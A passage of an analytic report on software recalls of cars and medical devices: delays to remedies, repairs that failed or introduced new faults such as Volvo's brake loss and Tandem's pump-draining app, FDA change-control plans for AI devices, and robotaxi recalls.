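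A manufacturer can also have corrected software well before it files a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), Rivian put its new driver-assistance software into vehicles on the production line on May 13, 2025. It filed the recall 118 days later. Until then, owners who had not installed the software had no recall notice telling them that it fixed a safety defect. Hyundai filed only eight days after correcting its production software.

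The starting date is harder to find when a problem surfaces through ordinary complaints. Before Ford filed its million-vehicle camera recall in May 2025, it had received 232 warranty claims in North America and several dozen complaints, including an allegation of one minor crash. *Ford Backup Camera Recall Affects 17 Models* gives these totals but not the date of the first complaint. Manufacturers include a chronology of how the problem came to light with the defect report, but NHTSA's completion study doesn't use those dates. This stage has no fleet-wide average comparable to the 61 percent for completion.

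The next wait, from filing a recall to having a repair available, is better documented. Software repairs can be ready sooner because nobody has to manufacture and ship parts. Hyundai made its repair available to dealers on April 16, 2025, six days after filing, according to its *Safety Recall 277* (2025). But someone still has to write and test the code. When Ford filed its million-vehicle recall on May 14, it planned to send only interim letters in June and expected repairs in the third quarter. For its smaller, dealer-only camera recall, Ford filed on June 27 and began notifying owners on September 4, 69 days later.

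Most manufacturers have a final remedy within 60 days, but in some recalls from 2010 to 2022 owners waited nearly 500 days. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026) lists the recalls that still had no remedy after 60 days, as of February 2026. Seventeen are Ford's. Several recalls on the list date from 2024, so those owners had waited more than a year. The list covers tires, child seats and other equipment as well as vehicles, and does not separate software faults from mechanical ones.

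If a remedy is faulty, vehicles that have already been repaired can need another repair. Hyundai's recall replaced an earlier one, and owners who had already had the first repair needed the second, according to Justia's *HYUNDAI IONIQ 5 2025*. Volvo's camera recall had the same problem on a far larger scale. Volvo had counted 381,641 vehicles as remedied by the end of 2025, but it filed a replacement recall on December 23. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025) states that vehicles repaired under the earlier recall also need the new remedy.

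## How often vehicle software repairs fail or cause new faults

Volvo is one of several carmakers that have had to repair the same cars twice. In AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, Todd Warren of the consultancy Envorso used NHTSA's recall database to count 232 software recalls in 2025, of which 31, or 13.4 percent, were repeat recalls. This is close to the invented fleet's 13 percent chance of a regression only by coincidence. Warren's figure includes repairs that failed without adding a new fault, and it is a share of one year's recalls rather than the share of repairs that later went wrong.

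### Envorso's count of repeat recalls

Envorso calls a repeat recall a "rework". AutoSoftToday numbers the recalls in a chain, with the original as generation 1, the first follow-up as generation 2, and so on (*Announcing Rework Tracking*).

The totals for repeat recalls conflict. Warren's article gives 31 for the whole industry, then 45 "when counting all generations", then 45 for Ford alone. The announcement gives 343 over four years, or about 86 a year. Some of these totals may include the original recalls, but neither article explains the difference. The announcement also ends with a chatbot's leftover offer to write a newsletter snippet, so nobody seems to have checked the text closely.

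Warren also attributes 42 percent of the repeat recalls to incomplete software fixes, 18 percent to failed OTA updates, 15 percent to a need for new hardware, 13 percent to gaps in testing and 12 percent to an expanded scope. These percentages can't be exact shares of either 31 or 45 recalls, because no whole number rounds to 15 percent of either total.

Envorso sells advice on software quality, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In *Every vehicle software recall since 1994* (2026), the firm explains that its argument to clients is more credible when people can check the evidence. Readers can check the entries by their NHTSA recall numbers, and some are wrong.

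The count also combines failed remedies with regressions, which is a larger problem for the harm model. It includes expanded recalls too, which may cover more vehicles with the same fault even if the repair works. Of Warren's five causes, only failed OTA updates explicitly include new faults. If every recall in that group were a regression, regressions would make up about 2.4 percent of the year's software recalls, compared with Li and Paxson's estimate of about 5 percent for security fixes. But regressions could also fall outside that group, because dealers can install bad updates too, and Warren's account of Volvo's camera recalls omits the brake failures that followed the first repair.

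### Volvo's camera repair and the loss of brakes

In April 2021, Volvo received its first report of a rear-view camera that would not display. NHTSA raised the problem with Volvo at a meeting on March 24, 2025. Three days later Volvo promised to fix the software, and on April 30 it recalled 413,151 cars. According to Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025), the company had 57 reports of the fault by the time it filed the recall, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

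Volvo's remedy for the camera problem was software version 3.5.14, which also changed the lane-keeping, road-sign and tire-pressure systems. The release notes listed a less stiff brake pedal just after starting the car, according to *Volvo Recalls 14,000 EVs And PHEVs Because Their Brakes Might Fail* (Dnistran, 2025). Volvo released the update on April 25, five days before finishing its investigation of the camera.

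Some Volvos with the new software version could lose their brakes on a long descent. Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), the first filing on the problem, traced the fault to version 3.5.14. It affected plug-in hybrids in "B" mode and electric cars in One Pedal Drive, settings in which the electric motor slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. The brake pedal might do nothing if the driver had coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without touching it, and the car gave no warning beforehand.

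Volvo had reports of three accidents by mid-June, none with injuries. It had heard of no crashes from the camera fault in four years. In the harm model, r was much larger than h. The repair replaced a nuisance that carried a small crash risk with a much greater danger, although in far fewer cars.

Volvo's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) gives most of the dates. NHTSA (2025) had told Volvo that the first version lacked the required chronology.

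| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| April 25 | Volvo releases version 3.5.14 | 0 |
| May 13 | First report of the brake fault reaches Volvo | 18 |
| June 11 | Volvo reproduces the fault in testing | 47 |
| June 12 | Volvo files a recall and warns owners | 48 |
| June 16 | Volvo gives dealers corrected software | 52 |

It took 47 days to notice and confirm the fault, and only five more to have a repair ready. During those five days, Volvo could only limit the danger. Its *Recall R10329* (2025) told dealers not to deliver affected cars and to advise customers against using the two driving modes. Volvo also planned to warn owners through its phone app.

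The brake recall covered 11,469 cars, after Volvo corrected an initial count of 14,014. Most were 2025 or 2026 models, and the older ones had all received a replacement brake control module. The fault therefore seems to have occurred only in cars with both the new software and a newer version of the module. If so, tests on cars with the older module would not have revealed it.

Volvo's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025) said wireless delivery of the corrected version, 3.6.4, would begin in the week of June 16. On July 15, 33 days after the filing, about 1,000 cars still didn't have it, and NHTSA issued a public warning. Volvo's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall* (2025), is also dated July 15 and offers a dealer visit to anyone who can't or won't install the update wirelessly. At the end of March 2026, 82 cars were still unrepaired, according to Volvo's *Recall Quarterly Report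 25V392* (2026).

### Dealers, not a wireless update, installed the faulty version

NHTSA's warning blames the brake defect on the "over-the-air recall remedy" for the camera. Dnistran reported that only dealers could install version 3.5.14.

Volvo's instructions to dealers support Dnistran. On April 30, Volvo told dealers in *Recall R10320* (2025) that version 3.5.14 was available in VIDA, the tool they use to load software into cars. Owners would get a letter asking them to book an appointment, and the notice offered no wireless alternative. The amended brake filing describes the affected cars as having "downloaded" the software, but that word could equally cover a download through a dealer's tool.

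NHTSA may have had the later stages of the camera recall in mind. Any car that went straight to version 3.6.4 wirelessly would also have received the camera repair. In NHTSA's figures, Volvo's total of repaired cameras rose by about 230,000 between the end of June and the end of September, which looks more like a wireless release than a rush of dealer appointments. Transport Canada also describes a Volvo camera remedy that owners could get wirelessly or from a dealer. Most likely, dealers installed the faulty version and many other owners later received a corrected one over the air.

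This makes the case weaker evidence against OTA updates than NHTSA's wording implies. Dealer delivery probably limited how many cars received the bad software. If Volvo had sent version 3.5.14 over the air in April, it might have reached many more cars during the 47 days before anyone confirmed the fault. Once Volvo had a correction, it updated roughly nine in ten affected cars within about a month, mostly over the air.

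### The camera repair also failed

Drivers soon complained about the camera again. Volvo opened a new investigation on July 7, 2025, ten days after it began mailing letters about the first repair, and finished it on December 19. The replacement recall, 25V-908, covers the same cars.

The first recall updated the camera module's software because Volvo believed that a fault code could disable the camera for the rest of a drive. The second updates the car's central infotainment software. NHTSA's records for the second recall list three causes: a failure to render the image, the setup of the camera link and the performance of the software system. Volvo's original diagnosis was therefore incomplete or wrong.

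Volvo's *Recall R10333* (2025) gives the release date of the new software as February 16, 2026, 292 days after the original recall. Dealers got it first, and wireless delivery followed in March, starting with the newest cars and reaching the oldest at the end of the month. Until then, the camera might still go blank in cars that Volvo had counted as remedied. The completion rate counts installations, so it can be high even when the repair doesn't work.

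Polestar, an electric-car maker affiliated with Volvo, issued three camera recalls (24V-477, 25V-280 and 25V-615). According to AutoSoftToday, all 27,816 affected Polestar 2s went through all three, and cars repaired under either of the first two still needed the third repair. Transport Canada also lists a recall of 2024 and 2025 Polestar 2s for a software fault that could cause a loss of brakes. Polestar advised owners not to use One Pedal Drive until their cars were repaired, so the fault closely resembles Volvo's.

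### Ford's cracked fuel injectors

AutoSoftToday lists five generations of recalls for cracked fuel injectors in Ford's Escape and Bronco Sport, and no other recall chain it tracks is longer. Ford's filings show a shorter chain, only part of which involves faulty software.

The original mechanical defect is that an injector in the 1.5-liter engine can crack and leak fuel onto hot exhaust and turbocharger parts, which may start a fire. Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-187* (2024) gives the leak rate as 19 liters an hour. Ford first recalled 521,746 vehicles in November 2022, according to AutoSoftToday's *Cracked Fuel Injector May Leak and Cause a Fire*. It installed software instead of replacing the injectors. The software watched for a drop in fuel pressure, warned the driver, shut off the high-pressure pump and reduced engine power. Dealers also fitted a tube to drain leaked fuel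 away from the hot parts, although Warren calls the fix "software-only."

Warren's second generation is a March 2024 recall of 42,652 vehicles. Ford offered the same remedy, but for vehicles with a combination of injectors and software that it had introduced in October 2022, so this was a wider recall rather than a second attempt to repair the same vehicles. Warren's fourth generation does not belong in the chain, because Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V442* (2025) shows that the recall concerns infotainment software and a rear-view camera fault.

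The third recall resulted from a failed installation. In March 2025, Ford discovered that 33,576 vehicles, about 6 percent of those in the two earlier recalls, lacked the leak-detection software although its records showed them as repaired. According to Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V165* (2025), the dealers' service tool had not loaded the correct version. Ford then told dealers to check the software part numbers before marking the job complete.

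NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) describes an inquiry, begun in April 2024, into Ford's remedy. The agency objected that Ford had left the defective injectors in place and that the repair might create new dangers by spilling fuel near the spark plugs or onto public roads.

Ford argued that the remedy did prevent fires. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V467* (2025) lists eight vehicles with cracked injectors that had caught fire, six of them without the updated software. Ford knew of no alleged injuries. The fire figures are consistent with a useful repair, but estimating how much the software reduced the risk would require knowing how many vehicles had it and how long they ran with it. The physical evidence was also poor, because investigators could not inspect the vehicles in seven of the ten fires in NHTSA's summary to find where the fire had started.

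Ford eventually agreed to replace the injectors and the fuel rail that supplies them. The July 2025 recall covers 694,271 vehicles, roughly 130,000 more than the first two recalls combined and 78 percent of the vehicles Warren lists under Ford's repeat recalls. The additional vehicles left the factory with the updated engine software. Ford expected to send owners letters about the new parts in late July 2026, more than three and a half years after the first recall. In the meantime, it offered the leak-detection software for vehicles that still lacked it. The software was a reasonable way to reduce the risk while Ford developed better parts, but it could not stop an injector from cracking.

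### Following repairs forward

Even if every entry were corrected, Envorso's 13.4 percent would not be a failure rate for repairs, because the repeat recalls were issued in 2025 but many of the failed repairs date from earlier years. The five Ford repeat recalls that Warren identifies as having the highest impact all follow recalls from 2022 or 2023.

Because the number of software recalls has been growing, the share of a year's recalls that are repeats can understate how often repairs fail. Suppose manufacturers issue 100 software recalls in one year and 200 two years later. If 20 of the first 100 repairs fail and each leads to one repeat recall in the later year, the failure rate is 20 percent, but repeat recalls make up only 10 percent of the later year's total. Counting repeat recalls can also overstate the failure rate, because one bad repair may lead to several of them.

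A better study would start with every recall from one year that offered a software remedy and follow each one for the same length of time. It would count the remedies that led to another recall, with separate counts for failed remedies, regressions and failed installations, and exclude recalls that only add vehicles. The table applies this method to three of the recalls described above.

| Original recall | Vehicles | Later recall | Time between filings | Reason for the later recall |
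|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo camera (25V-282) | 413,151 | 25V-392 | 1 month | Regression: loss of brakes |
| Volvo camera (25V-282) | 413,151 | 25V-908 | 8 months | Failed remedy: camera still faulty |
| Ford injectors (22V-859) | 521,746 | 25V-165 | 28 months | Failed installation in some vehicles |
| Ford injectors (22V-859) | 521,746 | 25V-467 | 32 months | Failed remedy: defective injectors left in place |
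| Ford injectors (24V-187) | 42,652 | 25V-165 | 13 months | Failed installation in some vehicles |
| Ford injectors (24V-187) | 42,652 | 25V-467 | 16 months | Failed remedy: defective injectors left in place |

All three repairs failed, but we can't estimate a failure rate from them because these recalls attracted attention for their failures. Their timing does suggest how long a study should follow each repair. After one year, a researcher would have counted Volvo's repair as a failure and both of Ford's as successes. A three-year follow-up would have caught all three failures, so a fair count for repairs offered in 2025 won't be possible until the end of 2028.

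Until then, Envorso's data support only a rough estimate. Removing the 12 percent of repeat recalls that Warren attributes to expanded scope lowers his figure from 13.4 to about 11.8 percent. Using his total of 45 instead of 31 raises the original figure to 19.4 percent. The true rate could lie outside that range, particularly if many failures never lead to a recall, but the rate of serious trouble with recall repairs still looks closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

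### Why the repairs failed

Incomplete diagnosis is the largest category in Warren's breakdown, and Volvo's camera recall is a clear example. A camera image can disappear because of the camera module, the link or the infotainment computer, and the driver sees the same message whichever is at fault. Fixing one cause may reduce complaints enough that the problem seems solved. Warren adds that engineers often overlooked how the timing of one module's work depended on another's.

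Volvo's brake failure had a different origin. The amended filing attributes it to a faulty change in the brake control software and lists Continental, a parts supplier, as the software's manufacturer. Nothing in the filings suggests that the camera fix affected the brakes. The two changes came in one package, so owners who needed a working camera also had to accept new brake software. The fault appeared only with a particular module, in certain driving modes and after a long descent. A smaller update containing only the camera fix would have avoided the problem.

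Installation can fail even when the new software has no faults. The 33,576 Ford vehicles without leak detection had been to a dealer, and the error went unnoticed until Ford compared its repair records with the software installed in the vehicles. Installing the wrong version, or none, leaves the old fault in place, but an error during installation can also disable something that worked before.

That may have happened in Ford's recall 25V-513. RepairPal says errors may have occurred while vehicles were receiving an over-the-air update to the module that controls their antilock brakes. The errors could turn on warning lights and disable both the antilock system and power brake assist, which reduces the effort needed to press the pedal. The car would then need more distance to stop. Warren says the model was the Mustang Mach-E and counts the case as a repeat recall, but it is one only if the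 original update was itself a recall remedy, and RepairPal calls it simply a software update.

Ford's delivery methods were the reverse of Volvo's. The faulty update arrived wirelessly, but owners had to visit a dealer for the repair, and Ford planned to start contacting them in September 2025. An OTA update can therefore spread a fault faster than the repair can reach owners. In the harm model, the slower repair lengthens T₂, the time a regression lasts, and removes much of the advantage of wireless delivery.

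Warren attributes 15 percent of repeat recalls to hardware that software could not repair. Ford's injectors are an example. More testing of the code would not have helped, because the software could only detect a crack after it had begun to leak. NHTSA objected that Ford had presented managing the defect as repairing it. Carmakers have a strong reason to try software first, since it is usually ready sooner than new parts.

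## Software changes and recalls of medical devices

Envorso counted recalls that followed an earlier recall. The FDA has published a broader count for medical devices, covering recalls that resulted from any change to software already on sale. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software failures. In 192 of those 242, or 79 percent, the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after its first production and distribution.

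This figure is a share of recalls and can't be converted to a failure rate per change, because the FDA didn't report how many changes manufacturers made. Like the FDA's root-cause codes, it doesn't separate changes to devices already in hospitals from changes to new ones. It suggests that in the 1990s most software faults serious enough for a recall were regressions or other faults introduced by later changes.

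### 79 percent or 8 percent

Chen and colleagues' more recent figures seem to contradict this. The six software codes in their main group cover 3,715 recalls. "Software design change" accounts for 157 of these and "software change control" for 126, or 7.6 percent combined. Among AI-enabled devices, the same two codes account for 7 of 75 software recalls, or 9.3 percent.

The two counts cover different years and products, so the difference between them probably does not mean that manufacturers became ten times better at changing software. The years differ because the FDA's public database, *Medical Device Recalls*, holds only recalls that the agency has classified since November 2002. Chen and colleagues also left out the riskiest devices, which need a stricter form of approval.

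The method of classification matters more than either. The FDA's older analysis established whether a later change had introduced the defect. The newer codes describe a root cause, so a mistake made while changing a program could be coded as "software design". That code covers 3,103 of the 3,715 recalls. If 79 percent of the newer recalls also came from changes, about 2,660 of them would have to be outside the two change codes. This is possible, but they would make up 86 percent of the "software design" recalls. Based on the codes alone, the share of recalls caused by changes could be almost anywhere from 8 to 91 percent.

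An older study shows how much the result depends on the method. In *Lessons from 342 Medical Device Failures*, Wallace and Kuhn sorted software recalls from 1983 to 1997, a period that includes most of the years in the FDA's analysis, by type of fault. They put 43 percent under faulty logic, 24 percent under faulty calculation and only 6 percent under "change impact", meaning that the developers had not examined how a change would affect the rest of the system. But when a programmer had incorrectly changed how a device counted, Wallace and Kuhn filed the recall under calculation, while the FDA would presumably have counted it among its 192. Both figures can be right, because Wallace and Kuhn classified recalls by the kind of mistake and the FDA by when it was made.

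### What individual recall reasons reveal

Each FDA record also includes a short reason for the recall in the manufacturer's words, which sometimes mentions a change that the FDA's cause code leaves out. In May 2025, Change Healthcare recalled software that hospitals use to monitor heart patients because a "software update may cause software to unexpectedly shutdown", according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Cardiology Hemodynamics* (2025). By the company's account this is a regression, but the FDA coded the cause as "software design".

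Other recall reasons only suggest that a software change was involved. In April 2026, Dexcom recalled the iPhone app that receives readings from its glucose monitor. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026), a low-priority file check could block the part of the app that processes readings. Users might then see old readings or miss an alert for dangerously high or low glucose. The fault affected versions 2.9.0 to 2.11.2, so an update probably introduced it, unless earlier versions had the same fault but were no longer in use. The FDA coded this recall as "software design" too.

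A month earlier, the maker of the iLet insulin pump recalled versions 1.4.2 and 1.4.3 of its software. These versions could delay readings from a Dexcom sensor and then switch to dosing without them, so the pump would stop correcting for high or low glucose. The pattern of affected versions is much the same as Dexcom's, but for this recall the FDA chose "software change control".

Philips recalled its Pinnacle software for planning radiation treatment in July 2025 and again in August. The stated reasons for both recalls describe a "software issue", and neither mentions a change. The FDA coded the July recall as "software change control" and the August recall as "software design". The FDA may have had good grounds for the different codes in documents that the public can't see, but a researcher who counts codes can't check.

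These few examples show that some recalls coded "software design" were regressions, but not how many, so 7.6 percent is probably a minimum for the share of software recalls that come from changes.

### An app update that drained insulin pumps

On February 12, 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that lets people view and partly control the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump. The new version could crash, and the phone would then restart it. Each cycle increased Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery, and the pump stops delivering insulin when it loses power.

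The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 affected devices and, by April 15, 224 reported injuries and no deaths. If every user had run version 2.7 every day from its release, the rate would be about 41 injuries per million device-days, compared with one per million from the old fault in the invented fleet. If the app caused all the reported injuries, the true rate was probably higher, because many users must have had the faulty version for less time.

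Tandem stopped distributing version 2.7 after 30 days and wrote to customers on March 26, asking them to install version 2.7.1. At that point the company knew of one injury that had needed medical treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. The count rose to 224 within three weeks. Some of those injuries may have happened after the letter, but many people probably had not connected a pump that had stopped working with the phone app until they heard from Tandem.

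The repair failed, and on August 9 Tandem warned that pumps might still lose power with version 2.7.1. It released version 2.8.2 on August 20. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) reports that on October 9, 240 days after the original release, Tandem told customers to delete the app and install version 2.8.2. The FDA coded the cause as "software design change" and still lists the recall as open.

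Tandem took 43 days to warn customers about the regression and another 136 days to warn them that the first repair was inadequate. Li and Paxson found a similar difference in security fixes. The app store could offer each new version to every user at once, so delivery was not the main problem.

App makers can also disable faulty versions that people never update. Dexcom's April 2026 notice, which covered a related app sold outside the United States, warned users that the faulty versions would stop working after April 30. This leaves no faulty versions in use, whereas carmakers struggle to get every recalled car repaired. But someone whose phone can't run the new version loses the app and its alerts.

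### Do more changes lead to more recalls?

The best evidence on how the frequency of changes relates to recalls comes from high-risk devices such as implanted defibrillators. To modify one of these after approval, a manufacturer must send the FDA an application called a supplement. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2019, along with 10,776 supplements. By the end of 2021, manufacturers had recalled 97 of the devices, some more than once. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall and a 32 percent higher risk of a Class I recall.

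Those numbers are weaker evidence about software than they seem. About 68 percent of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes, such as a new way to sterilize or weld a part, and only 15 percent changed the design or components. Dubin and colleagues did not count software changes separately, and the FDA attributed 21 of the 193 recalls to software design.

The study also shows only an association. Dubin and colleagues note that a heavily used device might attract both more modifications and more recalls. Defects could also lead to modifications, since a manufacturer that discovers a defect may need a supplement to correct it. The 28 percent also can't be compounded for a device with many more changes, because the researchers had to use the square root of the number of supplements to make their model fit.

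Few of these changes got a demanding review. The FDA required clinical data for only 132 of the supplements (1.2 percent), most of which extended a device to new uses. After adjusting for other factors, Dubin and colleagues found no link between these supplements and recalls, although such changes should carry the most risk. They suggest the clinical data may offer some protection, but with so few cases this is only a reasonable guess.

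The HeartMate II heart pump shows why it is hard to establish a link between a design change and a recall. In 2010 the FDA approved a design change to the pump's "bend relief", a part that protects the tube leaving the pump. In 2012 the manufacturer issued a Class I recall because bend reliefs were coming loose. Nothing in the FDA's database connects the two events.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

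In August 2017, the FDA published the expected failure rate of a pacemaker update before anyone installed it, which regulators rarely do. The pacemakers were made by St. Jude Medical, which had become part of Abbott, and had security weaknesses that could let a nearby attacker drain the battery or change the pacing. Abbott released new firmware, the software built into the device, to fix them. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reprints the FDA's notice, which gives failure rates from the company's earlier firmware updates. The last column below applies those rates to the 465,000 affected devices in the United States.

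| Malfunction | Expected rate | Implied number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Update stops partway and the old version reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

Patients had to visit a clinic to have the new firmware installed. The pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute for about three minutes while the firmware loaded. The FDA advised doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing equipment was available if the patient depended on the pacemaker.

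The benefit was much harder to estimate than the risk because no attacker was known to have harmed a patient this way. In the harm model, h was unknown and possibly close to zero, while p and r were small but measurable. The FDA therefore left the decision to patients and their doctors, who were to discuss it at the next regular visit.

In early results, about 0.62 percent of updates did not finish and left the pacemaker in backup mode, according to Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018). That is nearly four times the expected rate for incomplete updates, although the FDA's category covered only devices that went back to the old version. Abbott's technical staff restored or updated all of these pacemakers, and the company received no reports of serious harm.

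By November 2019, doctors had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports a total complication rate of 0.032 percent, or about 130 patients, most of whom had discomfort during backup pacing. Roughly 16 patients needed further surgery. Some of them had defibrillators with an existing hardware fault that could stop the update from finishing and leave the device stuck in backup mode, unable to deliver a shock. Like Volvo's brake failure, this problem arose only from the combination of new software and particular hardware.

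After two years, doctors had updated only about 25 percent of the active devices. Tesla's wireless recalls passed that share within their first quarter. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* still counts the update as a success, because the alternative was surgery to replace the implants. The slow pace also helped in one way, because most devices had not yet been updated when Abbott understood the hardware fault, and the company could prepare new clinic software to prevent the problem in those devices.

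A battery fault could push pacemakers in Boston Scientific's Accolade family permanently into Safety Mode, a limited backup state, after which a surgeon had to replace them. The company linked the problem to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. In September 2025 it announced an update to prevent the problem, but soon reported that the update had two "unintended behaviors", according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. Some wireless communication did not switch off when it should have, and a new daily battery test could give inaccurate results near a magnet.

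Boston Scientific said that neither problem affected pacing and told doctors to keep installing the update. If that description is right, the advice was sound, because the regression, though certain, did trivial harm compared with the old fault. A second update corrected both problems in March 2026, according to *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* in Cardiovascular Business. By then the recall covered more than 1.4 million devices.

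### How long software recalls take

Software updates for medical devices have historically depended on visits even more than those for cars. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) examined 523 recalls caused by software from 2002 to 2010. Manufacturers mentioned a software upgrade in 428 of them, but said the upgrade would be available online in only 13, none of which was a Class I recall. In most Class I recalls, the manufacturer sent someone to install the new software or had customers ship the device back.

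Updates that require a visit can still reach most devices. LivaNova said it had updated nearly 100 percent of the controllers for its LifeSPARC heart pump, Cardiovascular Business reported. Hospitals keep track of equipment like this, so a manufacturer can find it far more easily than it can persuade people with implants to come in.

The FDA's records give the dates on which a firm started a recall and the agency terminated it, but unlike NHTSA, the FDA doesn't publish completion rates by quarter. The table shows five examples. The first four come from the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Vivid E9 ultrasound system* (2013), *Class 2 Device Recall ACUSON SC2000 ultrasound systems* (2015), *Class 2 Device Recall 18L6HD transducers* (2017) and *Class 2 Device Recall Brilliance 64 CT System* (2015). The fifth, from AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0037-2018*, is one model in the pacemaker firmware recall.

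| Product | Start | Termination | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid E9 ultrasound | October 2013 | January 2015 | 15 months |
| ACUSON SC2000 ultrasound | October 2015 | October 2017 | 24 months |
| 18L6 HD ultrasound probe | March 2017 | March 2019 | 24 months |
| Brilliance 64 CT scanner | March 2011 | December 2015 | 57 months |
| Assurity+ pacemaker | August 2017 | 2020 | More than 2 years |

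Five recalls are too few for an average, and only the pacemaker recall was certainly about software. The other four products run on software, but their faults may have been mechanical or electrical.

These dates also measure exposure time poorly. The FDA terminated the pacemaker recall within about a year of Abbott's estimate that three quarters of its devices still lacked the update, so termination doesn't mean that every product has been repaired. A recall may also remain open only because of unfinished paperwork. The FDA posted the CT scanner recall more than four and a half years after the manufacturer began it, then terminated it five days later. Start dates can be uncertain too, as the agency's two pages on Tandem's app give March 5 and March 18.

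### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them, or 5.8 percent, a total of 113 times. Six devices accounted for 67 of those recalls, and one of the six accounted for 27.

Lin and colleagues attributed 75 percent of the recalls to software, while the figure from Chen and colleagues' codes is 46 percent, for a slightly larger set of devices. Part of the difference may come from 37 of Chen and colleagues' 162 recalls, which the FDA had coded as still "under investigation by firm".

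Many of these recalls had nothing to do with AI. In one, lubricating grease produced false marks on head scans, and in another a probe handle could crack. Lin and colleagues don't attribute any of the examples they list to an update. The share of recalls with change codes was slightly higher for AI-enabled devices, at 9.3 percent against 7.6, but the difference doesn't mean much, because with equal shares these devices would have had about six such recalls instead of seven.

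A recall of RayStation, another program for planning radiation treatment, did involve AI. The program can use deep learning to outline organs on a scan. According to the FDA, the manufacturer warned in January 2021 that some editing tools could go wrong when users applied them directly to those outlines. The resulting treatment plan might be more cautious or more aggressive than the doctor intended. Until the correction arrived, users had to convert the outlines to another format before editing them. The fault could occur even when the outlines were accurate, so testing the AI model alone would not have revealed it.

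Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an update had made an AI-enabled device less accurate, because they often don't know how accurate it was before. Of the public summaries that Lin and colleagues read, only 24 percent gave the device's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and 22 percent its specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears).

### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

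Manufacturers must validate every change to a device's software, and a significant change normally needs a new FDA review. This process is poorly suited to AI models, which companies may want to retrain often. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without another review.

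Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. The agency published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, including whether they will go to every device or differ from site to site.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass and the way users will receive it.
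- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner, but to release the new version only if it detects at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The company would need a new review to make the software look for tumors too.

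In the harm model, a plan shortens T₁ because a correction no longer has to wait for the FDA. It also commits the manufacturer to a set of tests before there is any pressure to ship a particular version. But the FDA no longer examines each new version before it reaches patients, and tests written years earlier catch only the regressions that someone anticipated. For example, a test of how accurately Tandem's app displayed pump data would not have shown that the app was draining the pump's battery.

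Recall data can't yet show whether the plans work. Chen and colleagues' list of AI-enabled devices ends in March 2024, before the final guidance. None of the 42 root-cause codes identifies a change made under a plan, so the FDA would have to file a recall caused by a faulty change under an existing code, quite possibly "software design".

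## Recalls of automated driving software

Driverless taxis resemble deployed AI more than pacemakers or family cars do. They learn part of their driving from recorded data, and one company can usually update the whole fleet itself. Their recalls also tend to involve bad decisions by a system whose parts are all working.

Waymo has the longest recent series of recalls. It had issued six by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and two more in November brought the total to eight. The Waymo rows below for recalls before November draw on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November rows draw on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's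 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company.

| Recall | Fault | How it came to light | Vehicles | Days from first known event to finished update | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2021 (21V-846) | False collision warnings and braking | Drivers' reports | 11,704 | About 6 | None reported |
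| Cruise, April 2023 | Misjudged an articulated bus and hit it | Crash | 300 | 2 | None reported |
| Tesla, December 2023 (23V838) | Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | NHTSA investigation | 2,031,220 | More than 4 years, still incomplete | Further crashes; NHTSA inquiry |
| Waymo, February 2024 | Wrongly predicted a towed pickup's path | Two collisions | 444 | 32 | None reported |
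| Waymo, December 2025 (25E084) | Drove past stopped school buses | Company monitoring, news reports | 3,067 | 56 | Yes |
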